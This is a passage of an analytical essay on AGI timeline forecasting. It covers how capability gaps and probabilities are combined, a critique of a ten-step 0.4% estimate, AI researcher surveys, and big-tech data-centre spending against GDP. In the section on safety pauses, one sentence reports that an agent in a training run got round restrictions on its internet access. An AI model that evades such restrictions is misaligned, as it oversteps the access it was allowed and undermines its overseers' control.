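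Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the problem differently, by taking their ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence rather than from the failures of current AI. They call this theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition. It doesn't change when a new AI model comes out, so the list of abilities doesn't grow. If a developer reaches 100%, critics may still say that the definition was too easy.

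The theory can miss abilities that nearly all adults share, though, because psychologists built it using factor analysis, which finds abilities on which people differ. If nearly everyone does something equally well, scores hardly vary and the analysis can't detect it. Psychologists had little reason to test, for example, whether office workers can remember what their job is throughout the day, but an AI might lack such an ability. Researchers have long noticed that the things people find effortless are often the hardest to teach a machine, a pattern they call Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution refined those abilities over a very long time.

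The blind spot is far from total, since the theory includes long-term memory, which was the widest gap in GPT-5's results. A list from psychology is probably more complete than a list of the latest chatbot's shortcomings. Adding an allowance for abilities that all people share would still be sensible.

### Ten years or two, 33% or 80%

Suppose a list of missing capabilities is complete and has five gaps, each of which takes two years to close. The work takes ten years if researchers have to close the gaps one after another, but two if they can work on all five at once. This eight-year difference comes entirely from the rule for combining the estimates, so improving the estimate for each gap wouldn't reduce it.

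Two years is too optimistic for the parallel case if the times are uncertain. If each gap is equally likely to take one, two or three years to close, the average is still two, but the project has to wait for the slowest of the five. The chance that none of them takes three years is (2/3)^5, or 13%, so the project takes almost 2.9 years on average. Working in parallel also requires enough people, because a single team saves no time by switching between gaps.

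Splitting up work also makes it harder to apply lessons from one part to the others. When Newman writes one part of a large program, he often learns something that changes his plans for the rest. If he gave that part to someone who forgot everything after finishing it, as today's AI agents often do, the lesson would be lost. So five groups working separately on capabilities such as memory, vision and planning may each finish in two years and then find that their results don't fit together.

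Probabilities raise a similar problem. Suppose each of five capabilities has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, and AGI needs all five. If they are independent, meaning that success with one says nothing about the others, the chance of getting them all is

0.8^5 = 33%

If the five capabilities all depend on one cause, such as whether larger models keep improving, they arrive or fail together, and the chance of getting all five by 2030 is 80%. But that chance could also be zero, even with the same 80% chance for each capability. This would happen if companies had enough researchers to close only four of the five gaps by 2030, and each gap were equally likely to be the one left open.

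The truth for AI probably lies between 33% and 80%, because progress in one area usually helps in others but doesn't guarantee success there. For example, suppose there is a 75% chance that scaling works well, in which case each capability has a 95% chance of arriving. If scaling disappoints, each has a 35% chance. The average for each capability is still 80%, and the chance of all five is

0.75 × 0.95^5 + 0.25 × 0.35^5 ≈ 58%

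Three forecasters could therefore agree on every item and still arrive at 33%, 58% and 80%. Published work on AGI differs as much in its rules for combining items as in its estimates. The AI 2027 forecast added up the times needed to close each gap. Khoja and Hiscott's grades suggest that the timeline depends on the hardest item, continual learning, with ordinary engineering closing the other gaps in the meantime. The best-known estimate that multiplies probabilities gives a far lower chance of AGI than either of these approaches would suggest.

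### Ten steps to 0.4%

That estimate comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which they entered in an Open Philanthropy contest. The contest defined AGI as something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This is a much higher standard than matching people on cognitive tasks, because it includes physical work and limits the cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders stress that very expensive superhuman AI, or cheap AI with uneven abilities, wouldn't meet it.

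They divided the route into ten steps and estimated the probability that each would succeed by 2043, assuming that all the earlier steps had succeeded. The last column shows the product of the probabilities up to and including that step.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms needed for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
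| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't delay AGI past 2043 | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Nor do wars, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 70% | 0.47% |
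| Nor do pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| Nor do severe economic depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives 0.4%, or 1 in 250, even though no single step looks hopeless and the geometric mean of the probabilities is 58%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the dangers of AI, thinks this kind of reasoning goes wrong so reliably that nobody should use it. *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates his argument with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

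A low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people, but it was a mistake to give him only even chances at the fifth stage if he passed the first four. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start. The earlier example with five capabilities works the same way. Someone who has watched four of them arrive should be almost certain that scaling works well, and should raise the chance of the fifth from 80% to 95%. People find it hard to make this adjustment in advance, because they have to imagine having already been wrong several times.

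Yudkowsky also thinks people avoid extreme probabilities, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. To get even odds from ten required steps, a forecaster has to give each step an average of 93%. Few people would say 93% ten times about a new technology. If they say 70% each time, the product is under 3%, and dividing the same work into more steps can make it even smaller.

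Multiplication is still valid, since the chance that ten things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Silver's forecast is also a single case, which people remember because the unlikely thing happened. Nobody seems to have compared a large number of multiplied forecasts with their results. A forecaster can also get a high number just as easily by listing alternatives. Ten independent routes to AGI, each given a 10% chance of working, add up to a 65% chance that at least one works.

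Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the objection, and their main defence is that their probabilities are already conditional. They would have given some of the later steps a much lower chance on their own, but raised it because AI that had passed the earlier steps would speed up the rest. They also point out that they didn't claim certainty about anything. Their estimates for single steps range from 16% to 95%, and they think the product is small because they are unsure about many requirements at once. They invited critics to fill in their own numbers.

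One critic declined because he couldn't tell what some of the steps meant. He also objected that many of them weren't requirements. Better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and a war can delay AGI by five years without pushing it past 2043. Such things should be added together as delays and savings. He compared multiplying their probabilities to saying that the sum of five random numbers has a 1 in 32 chance of being above average, because each number would have to be above its own average. The chance is actually 1 in 2, because a high number can make up for a low one.

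The authors replied that they had allowed for this in their estimates for wars and other disasters. For example, their 70% figure for war is the chance that no war delays AGI past 2043, not the chance that no war happens. This answers the point about wars but only partly answers the one about algorithms and chips.

Even if the last seven steps in the table were certain, the overall probability would rise only to 3.8%, so anyone who thinks AGI by 2043 is likely has to disagree about the first three. The lowest probability is for the running cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based it partly on how much computing the human brain does, and concluded that hardware and software would have to become about 100,000 times more cost-efficient. Critics replied that a similar comparison would make human-level vision look millions of times too expensive, when AI already matches people at many visual tasks.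 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they didn't expect AI to work like a brain and that it was already far better than people at some things, but they were estimating the cost of AI that could do nearly everything.

If the running-cost step had a 50% chance, the combined probability of the first three steps would be 12%. It would rise to 27% if learning faster than people were also 90% likely once the right algorithms existed. Both sides thought their deepest disagreement was about how much AI would speed up its own development, which affects all three steps at once. METR's report on Anthropic has since suggested that the speed-up is already large, which favours the critics if the report is right.

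The definition is also much of the reason the 0.4% is so low. Without the steps for running costs, robots and mass production, the other seven multiply to 9%, more than twenty times higher. That figure is rough, because removing a step changes what the later probabilities assume. Lifland and colleagues' recent estimate of a 35–65% chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 is still far above 9%, so the rest of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about AI.

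### The same future, 69 years apart

AI researchers' forecasts can differ by decades even when the definitions are almost the same. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecast gave even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

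These are the years in which the respondents' averaged forecast reached 50%, not the answers of a typical respondent. Each person gave three dates with a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves.

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the gap has appeared in every survey in the series, which the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. The group published the latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. Its dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

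| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 (published 2026) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

People may give later dates when they think about the parts of a problem. Respondents who got the question about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. This explanation would fit the experiments in which people who listed the steps of a task expected it to take longer.

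But the questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Others may have considered how long employers would take to adopt the machines, although the question told them not to. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, and Portfolio.hu reports that the latest edition doesn't settle it either. AI Impacts could find out more by adding the same four jobs to the question about tasks for a random half of the respondents.

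The survey does show that neither 2047 nor 2116 can be taken as the date when AI researchers expect AGI. A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Some people named the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, while others gave the chance that it would be reached within 10, 20 or 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34.

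Respondents also probably didn't work out their overall forecasts from the parts. For the 32 specific tasks that the survey asked about in both 2022 and 2023, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average. The date by which AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48. Forecasts built up from individual tasks shouldn't have moved so much more than the dates for those tasks. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, respondents may have had a general sense that AI was speeding up and applied it mainly to the questions about more distant milestones.

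Thinking about which jobs would be automated last didn't necessarily improve anyone's forecast. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by science. These jobs are close to the respondents' own work, and AI has since improved very quickly at much of it.

The latest dates also warrant some caution. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, so they were more than 18 months old at publication. Only 10% of the people it invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

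### The October 2025 list a year later

Khoja and Hiscott's list, on which only continual learning needed more than ordinary engineering, is now old enough for a first check.

Models have improved most clearly on visual puzzles. In ARC-AGI, a series of tests by the ARC Prize Foundation, a system has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Khoja and Hiscott wrote that models were still below human level on these puzzles, and suspected that perception was the problem. An engineer had enlarged some of the puzzles without changing their logic, which a person would hardly notice, and the models did much worse. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original version, ARC-AGI-1, which nearly closes the gap.

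This fits the grade of ordinary engineering, although developers reveal too little about their methods for anyone to be sure. It is weaker evidence that AI now sees well, because testers often give models these puzzles as text listing the colour of each square rather than as pictures. In that format, a larger puzzle also means a longer text.

The next test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, illustrates both Newman's point and the reply to it. It puts a system in game-like environments without explaining the rules. People can solve all of them, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The test revealed a new gap beyond the old one, but AI closed more than half of it in six months.

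GPT-6 Astra's result also shows how much the gaps overlap. On the same day, it scored 99.9% when the software around it used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The model was the same, so the 37 extra points on a reasoning test came from better handling of its working notes. Khoja and Hiscott would call this a contortion, since the model hasn't learned anything lasting. But if better notes can raise a reasoning score this much, a forecaster who estimates reasoning and memory separately will probably count some of the work twice.

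The other three gaps are harder to judge. There seem to be no published 2026 scores on IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if events in a video are physically possible. In earlier results, the best models were still close to chance on it after large gains in spatial reasoning and spatial memory, which suggested that this ability might not improve along with the rest of vision.

The last comparable figures for hallucination also date from 2025. No developer has publicly shown a model that keeps learning from its work over months the way an employee does. A year without a solution is only weak evidence that such learning needs a breakthrough, because ordinary engineering could easily take that long too.

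There seems to be no AGI score for a 2026 model. Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website. The progress on puzzles can't have changed the total much, because GPT-5 already had seven of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning, and full marks would raise its score only from 57% to 60%. Khoja later added a note to his article saying that the latest models had made him more confident in his forecast of even odds by the end of 2028, but he didn't say which results had persuaded him.

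The 2023 survey allows a longer check on how well researchers can rank the difficulty of listed tasks. Respondents expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in about 17 years, prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 22, and solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27. In September 2026, less than three years after the survey, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes. If the proof holds up, the researchers' estimate for the task they ranked hardest was more than two decades too long.

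## Does spending on this scale bring AGI sooner?

When Levin and Maas imagined a government trying to build AGI quickly on a budget the size of the Manhattan Project's, nobody was spending that much on AI. Four American companies now are, so forecasters can test part of the megaproject analogy against what actually happens.

### How much the companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft and Meta spend the most on AI data centres. Their capital spending, on lasting things like buildings and servers, was $410 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. After their first-quarter results in 2026, Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* put their plans for the year at up to $725 billion. Amazon and Alphabet then raised their plans, while the figure for Microsoft fell. At the end of October,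 Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the total at $720–740 billion.

US GDP was $30,762 billion in 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a page of official statistics. By the third quarter of 2026, it was running at $33.0 trillion a year (Richter (2026), in *Economy Is Running Hot on Strong Consumer Spending Growth*). The companies' spending as a share of GDP is therefore

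410 ÷ 30,762 = 1.3% in 2025

730 ÷ 33,000 = 2.2% in 2026

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Fitzgerald puts at 84% of their spending in the whole of 2024. That implies they spent about $250 billion in 2024. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that spending has nearly tripled in two years, which is consistent with this estimate.

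| Year | Capital spending of the four companies | US GDP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | $29.3 trillion | 0.9% |
| 2025 | $410 billion | $30.8 trillion | 1.3% |
| 2026 (planned) | $720–740 billion | $33.0 trillion | 2.2% |

The 2026 share is more than five times the Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4% and nearly three times the higher figure for Apollo, 0.8%. Each of the four companies matches the Manhattan Project's peak on its own. Amazon's planned $220 billion is 0.7% of GDP, and Meta's planned spending, the lowest of the four, is about 0.4%.

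Epoch AI (2025) had already made the comparison in its November newsletter, estimating that AI data centres could attract more than $300 billion by the end of 2025. That is about 1% of US GDP, which it noted was more than Apollo or the Manhattan Project at their peaks. The newsletter is unclear about whether the $300 billion is one year's spending or a cumulative total, which wouldn't compare well with the two projects' peak-year shares of GDP.

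### Why the shares aren't like for like

The companies build all over the world, so some of the 2.2% is spent outside the United States. When estimating data-centre investment, Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the largest cloud companies' spending happens in the United States, which would reduce the 2026 share to about 1.5%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a more direct estimate of 1.4% for the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. This estimate uses national statistics and includes other companies, but it has to attribute all unusually fast growth in computer spending to AI, which may not be quite right.

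Much of the equipment is also imported. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) points out that AI investment therefore adds less to American output than its size suggests. The Manhattan Project drew mostly on American workers and factories. A data centre full of chips made in Taiwan draws on them less than its price implies, though the buyer still pays the full price.

The biggest difference is what the money is for. All four companies use many of their AI chips to serve customers, whereas the Army had no customers for plutonium. Amazon's capital spending also includes warehouses. Google's cloud business had sales of $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and customers had signed contracts for more than $460 billion of future work.

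The published totals don't show how much of the spending goes toward developing better AI. A quarter of the 2026 total would be about 0.55% of GDP, still above the Manhattan Project's peak, while a tenth would be 0.2%, or half the peak. Anyone who says the world is already running several Manhattan Projects for AGI is assuming that the fraction is large.

The four companies also compete, so they pay for some of the same discoveries several times. The Manhattan Project could share results among all its laboratories and keep them from everyone else. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calls the analogy "somewhat inapt" because data centers can't be hidden when their cooling equipment is visible from space.

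Levin and Maas suggested that a sprint on 0.4% of GDP might take between 3.5 and 8 years, if the science was ready. With those reservations, a sprint that began in January 2024, when the companies were already spending about twice that share, would end between the middle of 2027 and the end of 2031. So the analogy hasn't failed yet, but it would start to look like a bad guide to the schedule if there were no AGI by the start of 2032. Its defenders could still say that the science had not been ready, which makes the prediction hard to refute.

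### How much computing power went into one model

Berg and Ho's hypothetical national project would spend $244 billion a year on computing. The four companies plan to spend about three times that in 2026, or twice that if we count only the American part, so by this measure the money for the project already exists. Yet the largest training runs with public estimates used far less than the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Berg and Ho thought the project could reach by the end of 2027.

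| Training run | FLOP |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 (early 2025) | about 4 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 5 × 10^26 |
| Hypothetical national project (end of 2027) | 2 × 10^29 |

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the most advanced models grows about fivefold a year. Two and a half years after Grok 4, at the end of 2027, the largest run would then use

5 × 10^26 × 5^2.5 ≈ 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP

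This is about a seventh of Berg and Ho's figure, and the trend wouldn't reach 2 × 10^29 until around spring 2029. The companies have the budget, but they haven't pooled their chips, which are spread across many sites, owned by rivals, and used much of the time to answer customers' questions. Berg and Ho assumed that one project would use nearly all of them for a single 100-day run.

Even the fivefold trend may be hard to keep up. Epoch AI has found that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre doubles about every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. Training runs can grow faster than the largest site only for a limited time, and to do so they have to take up more of it, last longer, or spread over several sites. Epoch AI expected the largest sites to have enough capacity until late 2027. Microsoft's planned Fairwater data centre alone should have about twice the 2.5 million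 H100-equivalent chips that a run would need by then.

### What the money did for capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one score, so it can compare models too far apart in ability to compare on a single benchmark. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen by 14 to 15 points a year with no clear further acceleration. The best score rose from 150 when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

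Spending roughly tripled over the same period. Dividing the four companies' total capital spending by 15 gives about $17 billion per point of improvement in 2024 and nearly $50 billion in 2026. This calculation is crude, because most of the money served other purposes and the scale of the index is partly arbitrary. A rise from 150 to 165 may represent much more progress toward AGI than the rise from 125 to 140 did, or much less. But if capability grew in proportion to spending, the index should have risen about three times as fast in 2026 as in 2024, and it clearly didn't.

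One explanation is that growing budgets sustain the trend. Developers have generally found that a language model improves by a similar amount each time they multiply its computing power by the same factor. Going from 1 to 10 units might help as much as going from 10 to 100. If so, budgets have to keep growing rapidly to produce steady progress, and a company that held its budget level would soon see its models improve more slowly.

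The other explanation is that extra money now has little effect. On this view, most of the improvement comes from better methods, such as training models to reason at length, and the index would have risen almost as fast with half the budget. The timing gives this some support, since the index began rising faster in spring 2024, before the largest increases in spending.

A made-up example shows why the index alone can't decide between them. Fivefold growth in training compute is about 2.3 doublings a year. Suppose each doubling adds 5 points to the index and better methods add another 3 points a year:

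5 × 2.3 + 3 = 14.5 points a year

Now suppose each doubling adds only 1 point, while better methods add 12.2:

1 × 2.3 + 12.2 = 14.5 points a year

The two cases look identical as long as compute keeps growing fivefold a year. If growth slowed to one doubling a year, the index would rise by 8 points a year in the first case and 13.2 in the second. Doubling the budget would help about five times as much in the first case, so a government considering it would want to know which case it was in.

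The best test would be to vary budget and methods separately. A developer could train several models with the same methods on different budgets, and others on the same budget with methods from different years. The large developers probably do some of this already, but outsiders rarely see the results. At best, outsiders can look for a developer whose computing power grew more slowly than its rivals' and see whether its models fell behind.

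A slowdown in spending growth may also give them a natural experiment. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, reports that analysts on average expect the largest cloud companies to spend about 3% of GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029. Spending would then grow only as fast as the economy, perhaps 5% a year, compared with about 70% a year since 2024. If a dollar keeps buying 1.3 times as much computing power as it did the year before, as Berg and Ho assumed, the computing power companies buy would grow by a bit more than a third each year instead of more than doubling. If the index still rose by 15 points a year in 2029, that would suggest the extra money had never mattered much.

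That test will be hard to interpret. Analysts may be wrong about the spending, since the companies' plans for 2026 alone rose from about $640 billion in January to more than $720 billion. If budgets stop growing, companies could also protect their research by giving it a larger share.

It is also too early to judge the effect of the money spent in 2026. A large data centre can take up to two years to build, and a developer needs months to train and test a model once the chips are running. Much of what the companies bought this year can't have affected any model on the index in September. The steady trend is good evidence against a quick, proportional return on spending, but only weak evidence about what the 2026 spending will achieve by 2028.

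It is unclear whether the companies can keep spending at this rate. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, finds that the four companies and Oracle made $556.9 billion of capital investments in the first nine months of 2026, while their businesses generated $542.9 billion in cash. Spending had not exceeded cash generated in any earlier year of the data, which go back to 2011. In the third quarter, Amazon spent almost 80% more than its operations brought in and raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt. But the $14 billion gap is small for companies of this size, and they have nearly stopped buying back their own shares to free up money. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that finance was unlikely to be the first thing to slow the growth of computing power.

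### What more money can't hurry

Money has shortened some parts of the work. xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre in 122 days, although its suppliers had expected it to take two years.

Experiments are harder to speed up, because developers use what they learn from each training run to plan the next. Suppose they increase training compute by at most ten times per step, and each step takes six months, including a training run of about 100 days and time to study the result. Going from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 2 × 10^29 is a 400-fold increase, which takes three steps, or a year and a half. A richer company could try more designs at each step, but it would still have to wait for the results before using them in the next. It might instead skip a step and accept a higher risk of failure, as the Manhattan Project did when it built full-scale plants without pilot plants.

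Electricity sets a different kind of limit. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that AI data centres in the United States used about 5 gigawatts and would need 20 to 30 by late 2027. It also puts the typical cost of a data centre at $29 billion per gigawatt. The American part of the four companies' 2026 spending would pay for

0.7 × 730 ÷ 29 ≈ 18 gigawatts

if all of it went on new AI data centres. So a single year's budget could in principle pay for more than three times the capacity that existed in late 2025. Epoch AI thinks the American grid can manage, since 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the country's average generation. But a company needs the electricity at one particular site, and the record for power at a single site has doubled only every ten months, against seven for computing capacity. The difference comes from chips that do about 40% more work per watt each year, which happens to be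 the rate Berg and Ho assumed.

Memory chips are also in short supply, so some extra spending can go to higher prices rather than more chips. Mint reports that memory prices have soared because AI companies want more than the factories can make. Techzine's *Quarterly results* says that Samsung, one of the few large producers, expects the shortage to get worse in 2027, while its margin has reached a record 72%. Meta raised its 2026 spending plan partly because components had become more expensive. If a company's budget and its suppliers' prices both rise by a fifth, the company gets no more computing power than before. Some of the rise in spending from 1.3% to 2.2% of GDP therefore went to chipmakers' profits rather than to more effort towards AGI, though the published figures don't show how much.

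A company can have money for data centres and still be unable to spend it on time. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity that it had arranged to use. The cut was only about 3% of its plan, but the budgets in the table wouldn't show this kind of delay.

Developers have also stopped training for safety reasons. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Buying more chips doesn't shorten such pauses, and may lengthen later ones if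 it produces capable models faster than anyone learns to control them.

Delays of a few weeks hardly change a forecast for 2030, but a long pause would. The lists of missing capabilities don't account for one, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included steps for delays caused by regulation and by AI itself.

### When AI does part of the research

Megaproject analogies and most lists of gaps assume that each year of work achieves about the same amount, though the AI 2027 forecast allowed for research to speed up. Unlike a half-dug canal, a partly developed AGI might make the remaining work much faster, because AI systems already write code and run experiments for the people who build their successors.

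For a list of gaps, this means that the labour needed for the later items depends on when researchers reach them. Take five gaps that would each need two years at today's pace, with researchers closing them in order. The total is ten years. If closing each gap makes research 1.5 times as fast, it falls to

2 + 1.3 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 5.2 years

But later problems may also be harder. If each gap takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the two effects cancel and the total goes back to ten years. If each takes twice as much work, the total rises to about 19 years, even with AI's help. The feedback therefore speeds things up only if the tools improve faster than the problems get harder, and we can't tell whether they will from a list that gives only the difficulty of each gap today.

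The index could be steady because AI is making researchers more productive while new ideas become harder to find. In that case, progress would slow if AI stopped getting better at research, even if budgets kept growing.

A September 2026 post from Anthropic offers some evidence on the size of the effect. The company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised that work. The figure needs some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has a commercial interest in Claude looking useful.

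Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings fit together better than they may seem to. If the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude did all of it instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast

To double the pace in this way, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. The calculation leaves out Claude's help with the other 74%, which could raise the estimate. It also leaves out the time people spend checking Claude's work and the time everyone spends waiting for experiments to finish, which would lower it.

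METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, but its plausible range started at 1.3 times as fast, so even these two accounts could both be roughly right. They would still lead to quite different forecasts. Ten years of remaining work at the old pace would take about 7.7 years at 1.3 times that pace and five years at twice that pace, assuming no further acceleration.

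AI systems that do research need chips, and so do the experiments they propose. A company can use its computing power to run more copies of Claude or to train more test models, but each chip can do only one of these at a time. If experiments are the bottleneck, a thousand more AI researchers would mostly add to the queue of untested ideas. Spending on chips would then become more valuable as AI research improved, because more good ideas would be waiting to be tested. This is probably the best argument that today's budgets will matter more in 2028 than they seem to in 2026.

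The order in which researchers close the gaps also matters. Better hearing would raise a model's AGI score without speeding up research much, whereas a model that could learn on the job would be more useful to researchers working on almost every other gap. Khoja and Hiscott considered continual learning the hardest gap. A forecast in which researchers close it last will therefore include less help from AI than one in which they close it first, even if both forecasts give every gap the same difficulty.
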